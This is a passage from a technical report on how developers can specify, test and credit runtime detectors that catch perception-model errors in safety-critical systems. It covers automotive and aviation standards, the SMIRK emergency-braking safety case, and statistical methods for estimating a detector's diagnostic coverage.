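They present the list as a proof of concept, and one of its requirements depends heavily on what counts as one classification. At five scores a second, there are 180,000 scores in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent would permit 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other half of the same requirement permits one. The two halves are compatible only if the developer defines one classification as something longer than a single score. An assessor would need to settle that definition before accepting either number.

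They then use ISO 21448 to evaluate and refine the requirements. The developer tests the check across many scenarios, estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the target. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The check then requests a safe state more often, so it should catch more departures from the ODD but also raise more false alarms.

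According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires continuous monitoring in operation and a new approval for any modified AI system before it returns to the road. A developer who retrains a learned detector on new data would therefore have to renew its safety case.

### How much the developer relies on the detector

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, covers AI in safety systems of all industries. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance and no requirements that a developer could claim to have met. It is still useful here because it classifies AI by how much safety depends on it:

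| Usage level | How the developer uses AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, but without automated decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Only during development |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it |
| D | Fully separated from the safety function, with no effect on it |

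A learned detector that reports to a conventional controller fits level A2. If the detector's alarm alone can switch off the emergency brake, there is a good case for A1, since the AI then decides what the system does. ISO/IEC add that the assessment of a diagnostic function can depend on whether it is critical to safety or one minor contribution among many.

Level C includes techniques that further reduce risk but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A developer can put a detector there by showing that the emergency brake is safe enough without it, but then cannot claim credit for any risk reduction the detector provides. A developer who needs that reduction to meet the risk target has to accept level A1 or A2.

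TR 5469 also sorts AI techniques into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I techniques under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, and developers must add other methods, such as further testing. For Class III, no known methods reduced the risk enough when ISO/IEC published the report.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469, explains the distinction in terms of a model's parameters. If engineers set the parameters by hand, or can analyse and verify them after training, they may be able to treat the model as Class I. The parameters of neural networks are often too complex for this.

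The classification makes simple detectors easier to defend under existing standards, but these often detect less than complex ones. The image-statistics monitor described earlier could plausibly be Class I, because it has four properties with two limits each and an engineer can inspect all eight numbers. An autoencoder is a neural network, so it would be Class II at best, yet it can respond to strange objects that image statistics miss.

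### Detection and switching

TR 5469 has a clause on "detection mechanisms for switching", in which a monitor's alarm makes the system switch to a backup. The monitor can examine the input, or it can compare the output with a known boundary or with an alternative model. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also mentions a second, simpler network that learns from the first network's outputs and from labelled data to predict how far the first network can be trusted.

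Switching to the backup is useful only if the machine can still reach a safe state. According to the report, inertia can carry a system into danger even after the backup has taken control. A car travelling at 13.9 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If the detector raises its alarm when the woman with the umbrella is 10 metres ahead, braking will make the collision less severe but cannot prevent it. A test that counts this frame as a successful detection overstates what the safety mechanism achieves.

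The report gives developers four points to consider, but sets no pass mark for any of them: which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear at runtime, how different monitors perform in benchmarks, and what intervention follows detection.

An alternative to switching is to restrict what the AI may do. A conventional function calculates a permitted range and cuts off any output outside it, an arrangement sometimes called a safety cage. But tight limits can make the AI behave just like the limiter. For example, if the emergency brake had to act whenever radar measured an obstacle, and could not act otherwise, the camera model would contribute nothing.

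Redundancy raises a similar independence problem. The report recommends combining it with diversity, for example by using different teams, training data, labelling rules or sensors. If the safety argument relies on redundant networks, the developer should show, including through simulation, that the networks do not fail together. This matters for a detector trained on the same pictures as the model it monitors, because the same gap in the data can affect both.

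TR 5469 comes closest to a coverage figure in its clause on statistical evaluation. The clause states that tests of a learned system cannot provide a hard upper bound on the error rate. They can provide a confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs, if the test data is similar enough to the data the system will receive in use.

The same clause suggests including rare, high-impact events in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This is sensible, but it changes what the detection rate measures. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the model's misses in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and fog accounts for a tenth of all misses on the road. The detector catches 90.5 per cent overall. If fog accounts for half of the misses in the test set, the same detector scores 72.5 per cent. The first figure estimates performance on the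 road, and the second gives more weight to a dangerous condition. An assessor can't interpret either figure without knowing the mix of inputs used to calculate it.

### Driverless vehicles and aircraft

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, including vehicles with no human driver to take over. The developer writes a safety case that has to address long lists of topics, called prompts. These include how the vehicle recognises that it has left its ODD, how it monitors itself for faults and how it responds to them. The prompts make it harder to forget a failure that a detector ought to catch, but they set no minimum detection rate.

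UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold once vehicles are on the road. For the emergency brake, a developer could track how often the model missed a pedestrian and the detector gave no warning. A rise in that rate would mean that the original argument no longer holds, even if the detector scored well in the laboratory.

Aviation guidance is more specific about what to monitor. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist or work together with people. According to the paper, applicants should enable the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified ODD, in both the range of each parameter and the parameters' distribution. The system should also be able to monitor whether its outputs stay within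 the specified performance limits.

The runway monitor described earlier would meet only part of the input objective, because it checks the range of each value separately. Checking the distribution requires an additional method, such as Mahalanobis distance. EASA's objectives describe a capability but do not specify what share of unsuitable inputs the monitor must catch.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a rulemaking proposal on AI trustworthiness meant to turn this kind of guidance into formal specifications. Because a notice of proposed amendment is a consultation draft, an applicant can use it to prepare but cannot cite it to claim compliance.

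### Revisions under way

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469 with a technical specification, TS 22440. Unlike a technical report, a specification can contain requirements that an assessor checks. The original plan was for one document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, with both requirements and guidance. In May 2024 the committee registered Part 1 as a separate project, and the series now has three parts.

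Part 1 will contain the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, its scope is AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The first two categories would cover both learned and rule-based detectors. Developers are to use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026. At this early stage, the text can still change considerably.

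ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for revision, though ISO lists the 2024 edition as published. In February 2026, ISO recorded proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements (ISO, 2026). Until ISO publishes replacements, a developer can cite only the 2024 edition.

The documents compare as follows for a detector that is meant to catch a model's errors:

| Document | Status | What the developer can claim | Figure for the detector |
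|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Standard, under revision | Diagnostic coverage, for random hardware faults only | Typical values of 60, 90 and 99% for hardware mechanisms |
| ISO 21448 | Standard | A lower remaining risk within the ODD | None; the developer sets a risk target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification, due for revision | A supporting role in the assurance argument | None; the developer derives requirements |
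| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, successor in draft | That the design follows published guidance | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Nothing until publication | Not settled |
| UL 4600 | Standard | Evidence in a safety case | None; the developer chooses indicators |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, with a rulemaking proposal from 2025 | That the system monitors its inputs and outputs | None |

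### Deliberate attacks

The two main automotive safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, do not cover attacks. A pedestrian wearing a jacket patterned to fool the car's perception system has not broken a component or misused the car. Car makers handle attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO/PAS 8800 does little to close this gap. ISO describes the document's subject as risk from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. No heading in the document's contents list mentions attacks or security. A developer could assign a learned detector the task of catching adversarial inputs, but would have to take the threat analysis from elsewhere.

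TR 5469 has the most material on the subject. It has a clause on malicious inputs, including adversarial machine learning, and mentions runtime checks on incoming data to identify attacks. It also describes filters that remove adversarial noise, and training that limits a model's worst error under an assumed range of manipulations. Some methods can prove that no change to an input within given bounds will alter the model's answer, though the report notes that they are difficult to scale to large networks. The report presents these as options for the developer to consider and does not require any level of resistance to attack.

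According to BSI, the planned TS 22440 will include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. EASA already expects applicants to identify security risks that machine learning introduces, as set out in its concept paper. Neither document specifies how many attacks a detector must stop.

Such a figure would be hard to derive from the statistical evaluation in TR 5469. The evaluation's confidence interval is valid only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that do not.

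## What does a safety case that relies on a detector look like?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts from a top claim, such as "the emergency brake is safe within its ODD". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until a test report, an analysis or a design document can support each one, and records the assumptions made along the way. An assessor can then challenge a single step without rejecting the whole argument.

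*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case of this kind, published because researchers had no open example to study. It covers the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and includes an OOD detector. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains its code, forbids its use in real vehicles.

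### The system and its operating conditions

SMIRK controls the brakes of a simulated car with a radar and one forward camera. It works in this order:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
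3. If the network draws a box, an autoencoder checks whether the contents look like the training data.
4. A few rules check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Borg and colleagues call the checks in steps 3 and 4 a safety cage, although the checks reject detections rather than limit an output to a permitted range.

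The team kept the ODD small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### A detector that stops the car from braking

In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian (ghost braking). They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

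SMIRK's detector is meant to control ghost braking. In the running example, by contrast, an alarm warns that the model may have missed somebody. SMIRK's detector runs only after the model has drawn a box, so it could not help the woman with the umbrella if the model overlooked her. If the model found her but the detector judged the umbrella too strange, the car would not brake. A false alarm from this detector therefore creates the other hazard, a missed pedestrian.

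This trade is acceptable because of the controllability rating, which is open to challenge. An emergency brake matters most when the driver has failed to react, which is also when they are least likely to compensate for a wrong veto.

### From the top claim to the detector

The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS has six stages and prescribes 34 documents, including requirements, data sets, test results and the arguments that connect them. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its allocated safety requirements within the ODD. Separate branches of the argument cover development and deployment.

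The development branch begins with the requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the component. For the "if" half, it must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision. For the "only if" half, it must "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The detector is responsible for meeting the second requirement. The direct support for the claim that it does so is a description of the safety cage, while the test results appear under a separate claim that the model meets all its requirements.

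The original requirement forbids all ghost braking, but after the split, the detector's requirement covers only false detections of unfamiliar-looking objects. If the model mistakes an ordinary roadside object for a person, the detector may accept the detection and still meet its requirement. Only a general limit on the number of false detections covers that case.

The deployment branch of the argument has to show that the requirements still hold in operation. Two of its claims rest on the safety cage: that the design monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently, and that it responds to them acceptably. The acceptable response is to withhold emergency braking and leave the driver in control. The cage has the form of a safety mechanism, since it detects a problem and reacts to it, but the evidence for it is the design, not a record of alarms in use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in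 MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in production and found a similar gap, with monitoring signals rarely connected to compliance evidence.

### Building the detector and setting its threshold

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road barely changed the average error. They then tried three ways of cutting out the area around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the model's bounding box to a fixed shape worked best, so the final detector no longer receives the rest of the scene.

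The detector rejects an object when the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the detector would reject about as many images as there were outliers in the validation data, which they had held out from the training images. The outliers were pictures of a cylinder, which made up 0.23 per cent of the development data. If the 27,843 validation images contained the same share, the detector would reject about 64 of them. The threshold therefore depends on how many cylinder pictures the developers chose to include, which is unrelated to how often strange objects appear on a road.

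The detector is switched off for objects less than 10 metres away, because at that range its errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped too much. The team attributes the overlap to a shortage of close-up training images. At 70 km/h the car covers 10 metres in half a second, so the detector will usually have examined an object before it gets that close. But if something first appears within 10 metres, only the plausibility rules can stop a ghost detection from triggering the brakes.

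The other decision is that once the detector rejects an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later frames contain. The team justifies this rule on the grounds that the ODD allows only one object at a time. Under the rule, one false alarm on a real pedestrian can cancel braking for the whole encounter.

### What the tests found

The objects in the images came from the simulator's catalogue of eight human figures and five basic shapes. The team used three figures and the cylinder for development, and the sphere, the cone and two other figures for internal tests. For the final verification, engineers who had not developed the model ran tests with a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid. The verification set contains 208,884 images but only two kinds of unfamiliar object, the cube and the pyramid.

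The results on the verification data were as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

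The percentages in the first row look low partly because nearly 4 per cent of the images contain no pedestrian to detect.

The safety case needs the detector because the model exceeds the limit on false detections without it. The detector cuts the number within 80 metres by 93 per cent, from 330 to 23, and none of those 23 is a basic shape. Most are poorly fitted boxes around a distant child, and Borg and colleagues point out that braking for a child is correct even if the box is poor.

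The detector also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, about nine for every false detection it removed. All 2,762 were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. On the internal test data, which contained different pedestrians, it had rejected only 20 correct detections while removing 431 false ones.

The road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762. He was absent from the training data, so the autoencoder presumably classed him as unusual, although the perception model had detected him without difficulty. If the three figures appeared equally often at close range, as they did in the data overall, SMIRK missed him in about 9 per cent of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7 per cent limit. The team checked that limit for the data as a whole and for children, but did not report a result for the road worker.

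For the last row of the table, the written requirement and the table of results give different limits. The requirement is that 99 per cent of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, so 1 per cent may fail, but the table of results allows 3 per cent. SMIRK with the detector meets only the 3 per cent limit, whereas the model alone would have met both.

The team then tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked for every pedestrian at the first possible moment, including the road worker in four scenarios. It hit two pedestrians, who started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. In one collision, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second, and in the other it barely slowed the car.

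SMIRK did not brake for a shape in any of the 26 runs that included one. Even if those runs had been independent random samples of encounters with strange objects, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that ghost braking occurs in fewer than about 11 per cent of such encounters.

### Where the argument rests on assumptions

The largest assumption is that cubes and pyramids can stand in for everything a real camera might mistake for a person. A simulation contains only the objects someone has scripted. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the validity of their negative examples, and say that the natural variation in data from real roads would be completely different. The detector rejected every shape, but the test does not show how it would treat a scarecrow or a life-size advertisement showing a person. An autoencoder trained on pictures of people might reconstruct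 the advertisement well enough for the detector to accept it.

That example also shows how the detector and the perception model could fail together. Suppose the model mistakes 5 in 100 strange objects for people, and the detector accepts 10 in 100. If the failures are independent, 0.5 in 100 objects will both fool the model and get past the detector. If the detector accepts every object that fools the model, that figure rises to 5 in 100, and the detector prevents none of the model's errors. SMIRK's two networks learned from the same development data, so they may share its gaps. Tests of the two together found no failures on the shapes, but the safety case contains no claim or evidence that the networks fail independently on other objects.

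The radar is another weak point, because the camera model examines an object only if the radar has reported it. The simulated radar gave all pedestrians the same signature and all shapes a simple spherical signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

The safety case also depends on work that it does not cover. RISE assumes that the hazard analysis allocated the right requirements to the learned component and that the surrounding development process complies with ISO 26262. RISE gives no assurance for external software, although both the pedestrian model and the autoencoder use third-party code. It also excluded deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does, and left them to future work.

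### What credit the detector receives

Borg and colleagues say they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its ODD. They do not claim any diagnostic coverage for the detector. They credit it only with bringing the false detection rate below the limit, and that result depends on the mix of test images. About half of the model's 330 false detections within 80 metres were pyramids, and most of the others were children with badly fitting bounding boxes. If the verification set had contained no shapes, the model alone would have had a false detection rate of about 0.11 per cent, just above the 0.1 per cent limit.

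They also leave open how the safety case would apply to a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to transfer, but not the work on data and deployment, which would change the most. They also did not study how other assistance systems that share a real car's sensors and brakes would affect the argument.

Members of the team have since built on the work. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson offer the system to other researchers as a test subject for requirements engineering, testing and verification. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) call their earlier autoencoder detector, evidently SMIRK's, a "safety mechanism". They then move from simulated images to real ones. They applied the Mahalanobis distance to three networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and rejected pixels whose outputs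 lay too far from those of correctly labelled training pixels.

They tested the networks on four driving data sets, three of which the networks had not trained on. Rejecting pixels greatly reduced the error among those that remained, but left more of the image unlabelled. To show how a developer could use this trade-off, they assumed that the error must be no more than 15 per cent and that at least half of the pixels must have accepted labels. The second requirement prevents a developer from meeting the first by rejecting almost every pixel. They call the share of pixels with accepted labels "coverage", which is unrelated to diagnostic coverage.

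## Can diagnostic coverage be measured for a detector?

A developer can always divide the number of errors a detector caught by the number the model made. SMIRK's detector, for example, removed 93 per cent of the model's false detections within 80 metres. Diagnostic coverage for a memory chip is calculated the same way, but the result means something different for a learned model, because nobody has a list of the ways the model fails or how often each one occurs.

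### From fault rates to a conditional probability

Suppose a memory chip has 1,000 FIT of dangerous faults, of which 800 FIT flip one digit and 200 FIT flip two. A parity check catches all of the single flips and none of the double ones, so its coverage is 80 per cent. In general, if fault mode i has the rate λᵢ and the check catches a share cᵢ of it,

DC = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Nobody can determine the rates λᵢ for a perception model. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) said the inability to produce failure models for machine learning is one reason runtime monitors are hard to specify.

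*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) accepts that software fails systematically, but argues that developers can still estimate how often operation will trigger the faults that remain. On this view, the randomness comes from the inputs instead of the hardware, so a model can have a failure rate even though the same input in the same state always gives the same output.

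On this view, a detector's coverage is a conditional probability, namely the probability of an alarm given that the model has made a dangerous error. Write q_k for the share of inputs that arrive under condition k (fog, say), m_k for the rate at which the model makes dangerous errors there, and c_k for the share of those errors that the detector catches. Then

C = P(alarm | dangerous error) = Σ_k q_k m_k c_k / Σ_k q_k m_k

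The product q_k m_k replaces the hardware failure rate. q_k changes when the car moves from Seville to Bergen, and m_k changes whenever the developers retrain the model. A coverage figure therefore applies only to one combination of detector, model and mix of driving conditions, whereas a parity check has roughly the same coverage wherever the car goes.

The developer must also decide which errors are dangerous. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) point out in *CUBICS* that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is more critical than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. If the detector is better at flagging the distant misses, counting every miss will overstate its coverage of dangerous errors.

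### How many errors does a test need?

Even with the mix of conditions settled, the developer has to estimate C from a limited number of model errors. Suppose the true coverage were only 90 per cent. The chance that the detector would still catch n independent errors out of n is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 errors and 4.7 per cent for 29. So if a detector catches 29 out of 29, the developer can claim a coverage above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent, the same calculation gives 299 errors. A single miss by the detector raises both numbers by more than half:

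| Coverage to be shown, at 95% confidence | Errors needed if the detector catches all | Errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| above 60% | 6 | 10 |
| above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The detector caught 90 of the emergency brake's 100 misses, a measured coverage of 90 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, this result shows only that its true coverage is above about 84 per cent, which is not enough for the medium band.

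These numbers count model errors, which a good model seldom makes. If the model misses one pedestrian in every 1,000 encounters, the developer needs about 299,000 encounters to collect 299 misses. Somebody has to label every encounter, because an empty output looks the same whether or not a person was there. If retraining halves the miss rate, the next test needs twice as many encounters, and the old misses are out of date because the new model fails on different images.

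Developers can produce errors faster by adding artificial fog or staging difficult crossings. This is a good way to estimate the individual shares c_k, but not C, because the developer has chosen how common each condition is.

Independence is harder still to arrange. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is in view for three seconds and the model misses her throughout. At 10 frames a second that makes 30 missed frames, one more than the table asks for, but they all show the same woman with the same umbrella. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

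n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per encounter and ρ the correlation between the detector's results within an encounter. With ten such encounters and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 missed frames are worth about 11 independent errors. If the detector flagged every one of them, the developer could claim a coverage above 76 per cent, not 99.

Separate encounters can be related too. Herd and colleagues give the example of failures that cluster around people in dark clothing at night. Similarly, nearly all of the pedestrians that the SMIRK team's detector wrongly rejected were the same simulated road worker. A test with thousands of images of him covers only one road worker.

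### Crediting a detector in a failure target

Kläs and colleagues show how measured coverage could be used in a safety calculation. In their example, a component that looks for stop signs on German roads must not miss a sign without giving a warning in more than 0.2 per cent of cases, and they require 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit. If testing were the only evidence, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images.

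They then allow for use outside the intended scope, for example after the car has crossed into France. They estimate that this happens with a probability of 0.0005 and assume the worst, that the model always fails there. Writing p_test for the upper bound on the failure rate from testing, p_out for the probability of being out of scope and c for the lower bound on the detector's coverage, the condition is

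p_test × (1 − p_out − c) + p_out ≤ 0.002

Without a detector, c is zero and the tests must show a failure rate of at most about 0.0015. With one, the developers run it on the roughly 200 failures that they expect among the 100,000 images. Suppose it catches 85 of them, or 42.5 per cent. At 99.99 per cent confidence this supports a coverage of only 0.30, and the permitted failure rate becomes

(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0021

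A detector with half the coverage of the lowest hardware band still allows the model's failure rate in testing to be about 40 per cent higher than would be acceptable without the detector. Kläs and colleagues can give this partial credit because they calculate with the measured coverage instead of checking whether it reaches a band.

They also work out what happens if 0.1 per cent of the test images carry a wrong label. In the worst case each wrong label hides a real failure, so the whole 0.1 per cent comes off the permitted rate:

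| Evidence in the calculation | Permitted failure rate in testing | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Allowing for out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Adding detection of the model's failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Adding a satellite position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The labelling errors outweigh the detector's gains. The numbers are invented for illustration, but a developer who wants credit for a detector would benefit from checking the labels first.

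The position check in the last row detects that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that leaving Germany accounts for half of all out-of-scope use and that the check catches 99 per cent of it. They credit such a check because a developer can estimate both figures from fleet data. They consider it "questionable" to credit advanced out-of-scope detectors, which learn what familiar inputs look like. Because the developer has representative data only from inside the scope, they can measure such a detector's false alarm rate but not the share of out-of-scope inputs it catches. Kläs and colleagues still recommend fitting one as a last line of defence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, likewise conclude that rigorous monitor design depends heavily on whether data from outside the operational domain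 is available.

With enough labelled errors, a developer can therefore measure the share of ordinary failures that a detector catches inside the ODD, but not the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches, even though many detectors are designed for those inputs. Benchmarks use collections of strange images as a substitute, but these may not represent what a vehicle encounters on the road.

### What happens when the model improves?

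The formula for C also implies that a detector's coverage may change when the model is retrained. A developer who has measured C once can multiply the retrained model's error rate by (1 − C) to get the rate of undetected errors only if retraining leaves C unchanged. In that case, the calculation takes much less work than testing the model and detector together after every retraining.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The monitor detects imminent collisions, not images that the network cannot handle, so it is not an input detector, but its coverage depends on the network in the same way.

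They saved five versions of the network during training and gave each the same 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 trips at four traffic levels with four random variations. Each run went ahead without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same run with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that it prevented. These are the results for the second and the last version:

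| | Second version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic:** crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles:** crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the last version on its own crashed 26 per cent less often than the second, but with the monitor running on both, it crashed 18 per cent more often. The same reversal occurred at all four traffic levels. A developer who had measured coverage on the second version and applied it to the last would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

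Suppose the pedestrian model misses 80 people in the dark and 20 who are half hidden, and the detector catches 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. It catches 78 of the 100 misses, so coverage is 78 per cent and 22 misses get through. Retraining on night images cuts the misses in the dark to 10. The detector now catches 15 of the 30 remaining misses, so coverage drops to 50 per cent, but the car is safer because only 15 get through. If the retrained model also misses 35 half-hidden people instead of 20, about 25 misses get through, and the car is more dangerous than before retraining even though the model makes fewer than half as many errors.

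Coverage can therefore fall without the car becoming less safe. As long as the detector catches the same share of each kind of error, safety gets worse only if the model makes more errors of a kind the detector often misses. The overall coverage figure can't show whether that has happened.

Terrosi and colleagues offer their experiment as proof that the effect exists, not as evidence that it is common. Their cars were immature and crashed every few kilometres, and the set-up did not let the monitor cause accidents of its own. But a safety case cannot simply assume that the effect is rare, and they conclude that developers need to assess the network and its monitor together after every change. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) describes one way to do this, which measures the safety gained by comparing the system with and without its monitor.

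The problem predates machine learning. In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied programs in which a main part does the computation and a second part checks it. They showed that this arrangement poses the same assessment difficulties as running several separately written versions of a program, which may fail on the same inputs.

A checker with no faults would catch every failure its specification covers, however the mix of failures changed. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse systems that pair a conventional component, which presumably has faults, with one simple enough to support a plausible claim of perfection. A check that the car is travelling below 70 km/h might be simple enough. A detector of model errors is a poor candidate, because nobody can write down in advance which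 images the model will get wrong. The only sure exception is a detector that warns on every input, and *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that this makes the network safe but its performance bad.

### Risk-coverage curves

A detector can always increase its diagnostic coverage by raising more alarms, so some researchers report the trade-off between the two. Henriksson's *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023) plots the error that remains among accepted outputs, called "risk", against the share of outputs accepted, called "coverage". Each alarm threshold gives one point on the curve.

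His example is a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, with risk defined as one minus the intersection over union. To bring the risk down to 0.05, the detector has to reject 38 per cent of the pixels. No threshold would meet a requirement of 0.02, so the developer would have to improve the network, narrow the ODD or change the requirement. A diagnostic coverage figure would not show this limit.

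A developer can convert the curve into diagnostic coverage for errors that can be counted. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 frames wrong, and with the detector it accepts 620 frames, of which 5 per cent, or 31, are wrong. The detector has caught the other 69 errors, so its diagnostic coverage is 69 per cent. It has also rejected 311 frames that the model handled correctly.

The curve describes only the images in the test. Henriksson's example uses the network's training set, on which networks usually do better than on new images. To claim that a point on the curve holds on the road, a developer needs new data with a realistic mix of conditions, and a confidence interval around the point.

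### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound provides such a margin. It has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε". If a detector makes no errors on n independent examples, the bound holds once n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. An error rate of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires 300 examples, close to the 299 above. If the detector makes errors, a standard version of the bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. With 1,000 examples and an observed rate of 1 per cent, the developer can claim, at the same confidence, that the error rate is at most 4.9 per cent.

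In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) derive a bound of this kind for a detector built on a variational autoencoder, which turns each image into a probability distribution over codes. They sample from the distribution of codes, count how often the samples violate the detector's limits, and use the count to bound the detection error on unfamiliar inputs. They check the guarantee on images from a driving simulator.

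Such a bound is valid for any distribution of inputs, provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Kläs and colleagues say developers cannot arrange this for unfamiliar inputs. Sampling codes instead of images provides plenty of examples, but the guarantee then depends on how well the codes represent the strange things a real camera will record. The guarantee also concerns only whether the detector recognises an input as unfamiliar, so a developer who wants diagnostic coverage still has to connect that to the perception model's errors.

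### Updating the figure during operation

If the test data cannot represent real driving conditions, the developer can keep counting successes and failures once the car is on the road. Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS for this purpose. It divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and counts successes and failures separately in each. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in the car without influencing the car's behavior.

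CUBICS uses subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps track of how much evidence stands behind a number. After r successes and s failures, it assigns

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no prior preference, the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues applied this to a perception model that looks for people in photographs of American streets:

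| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
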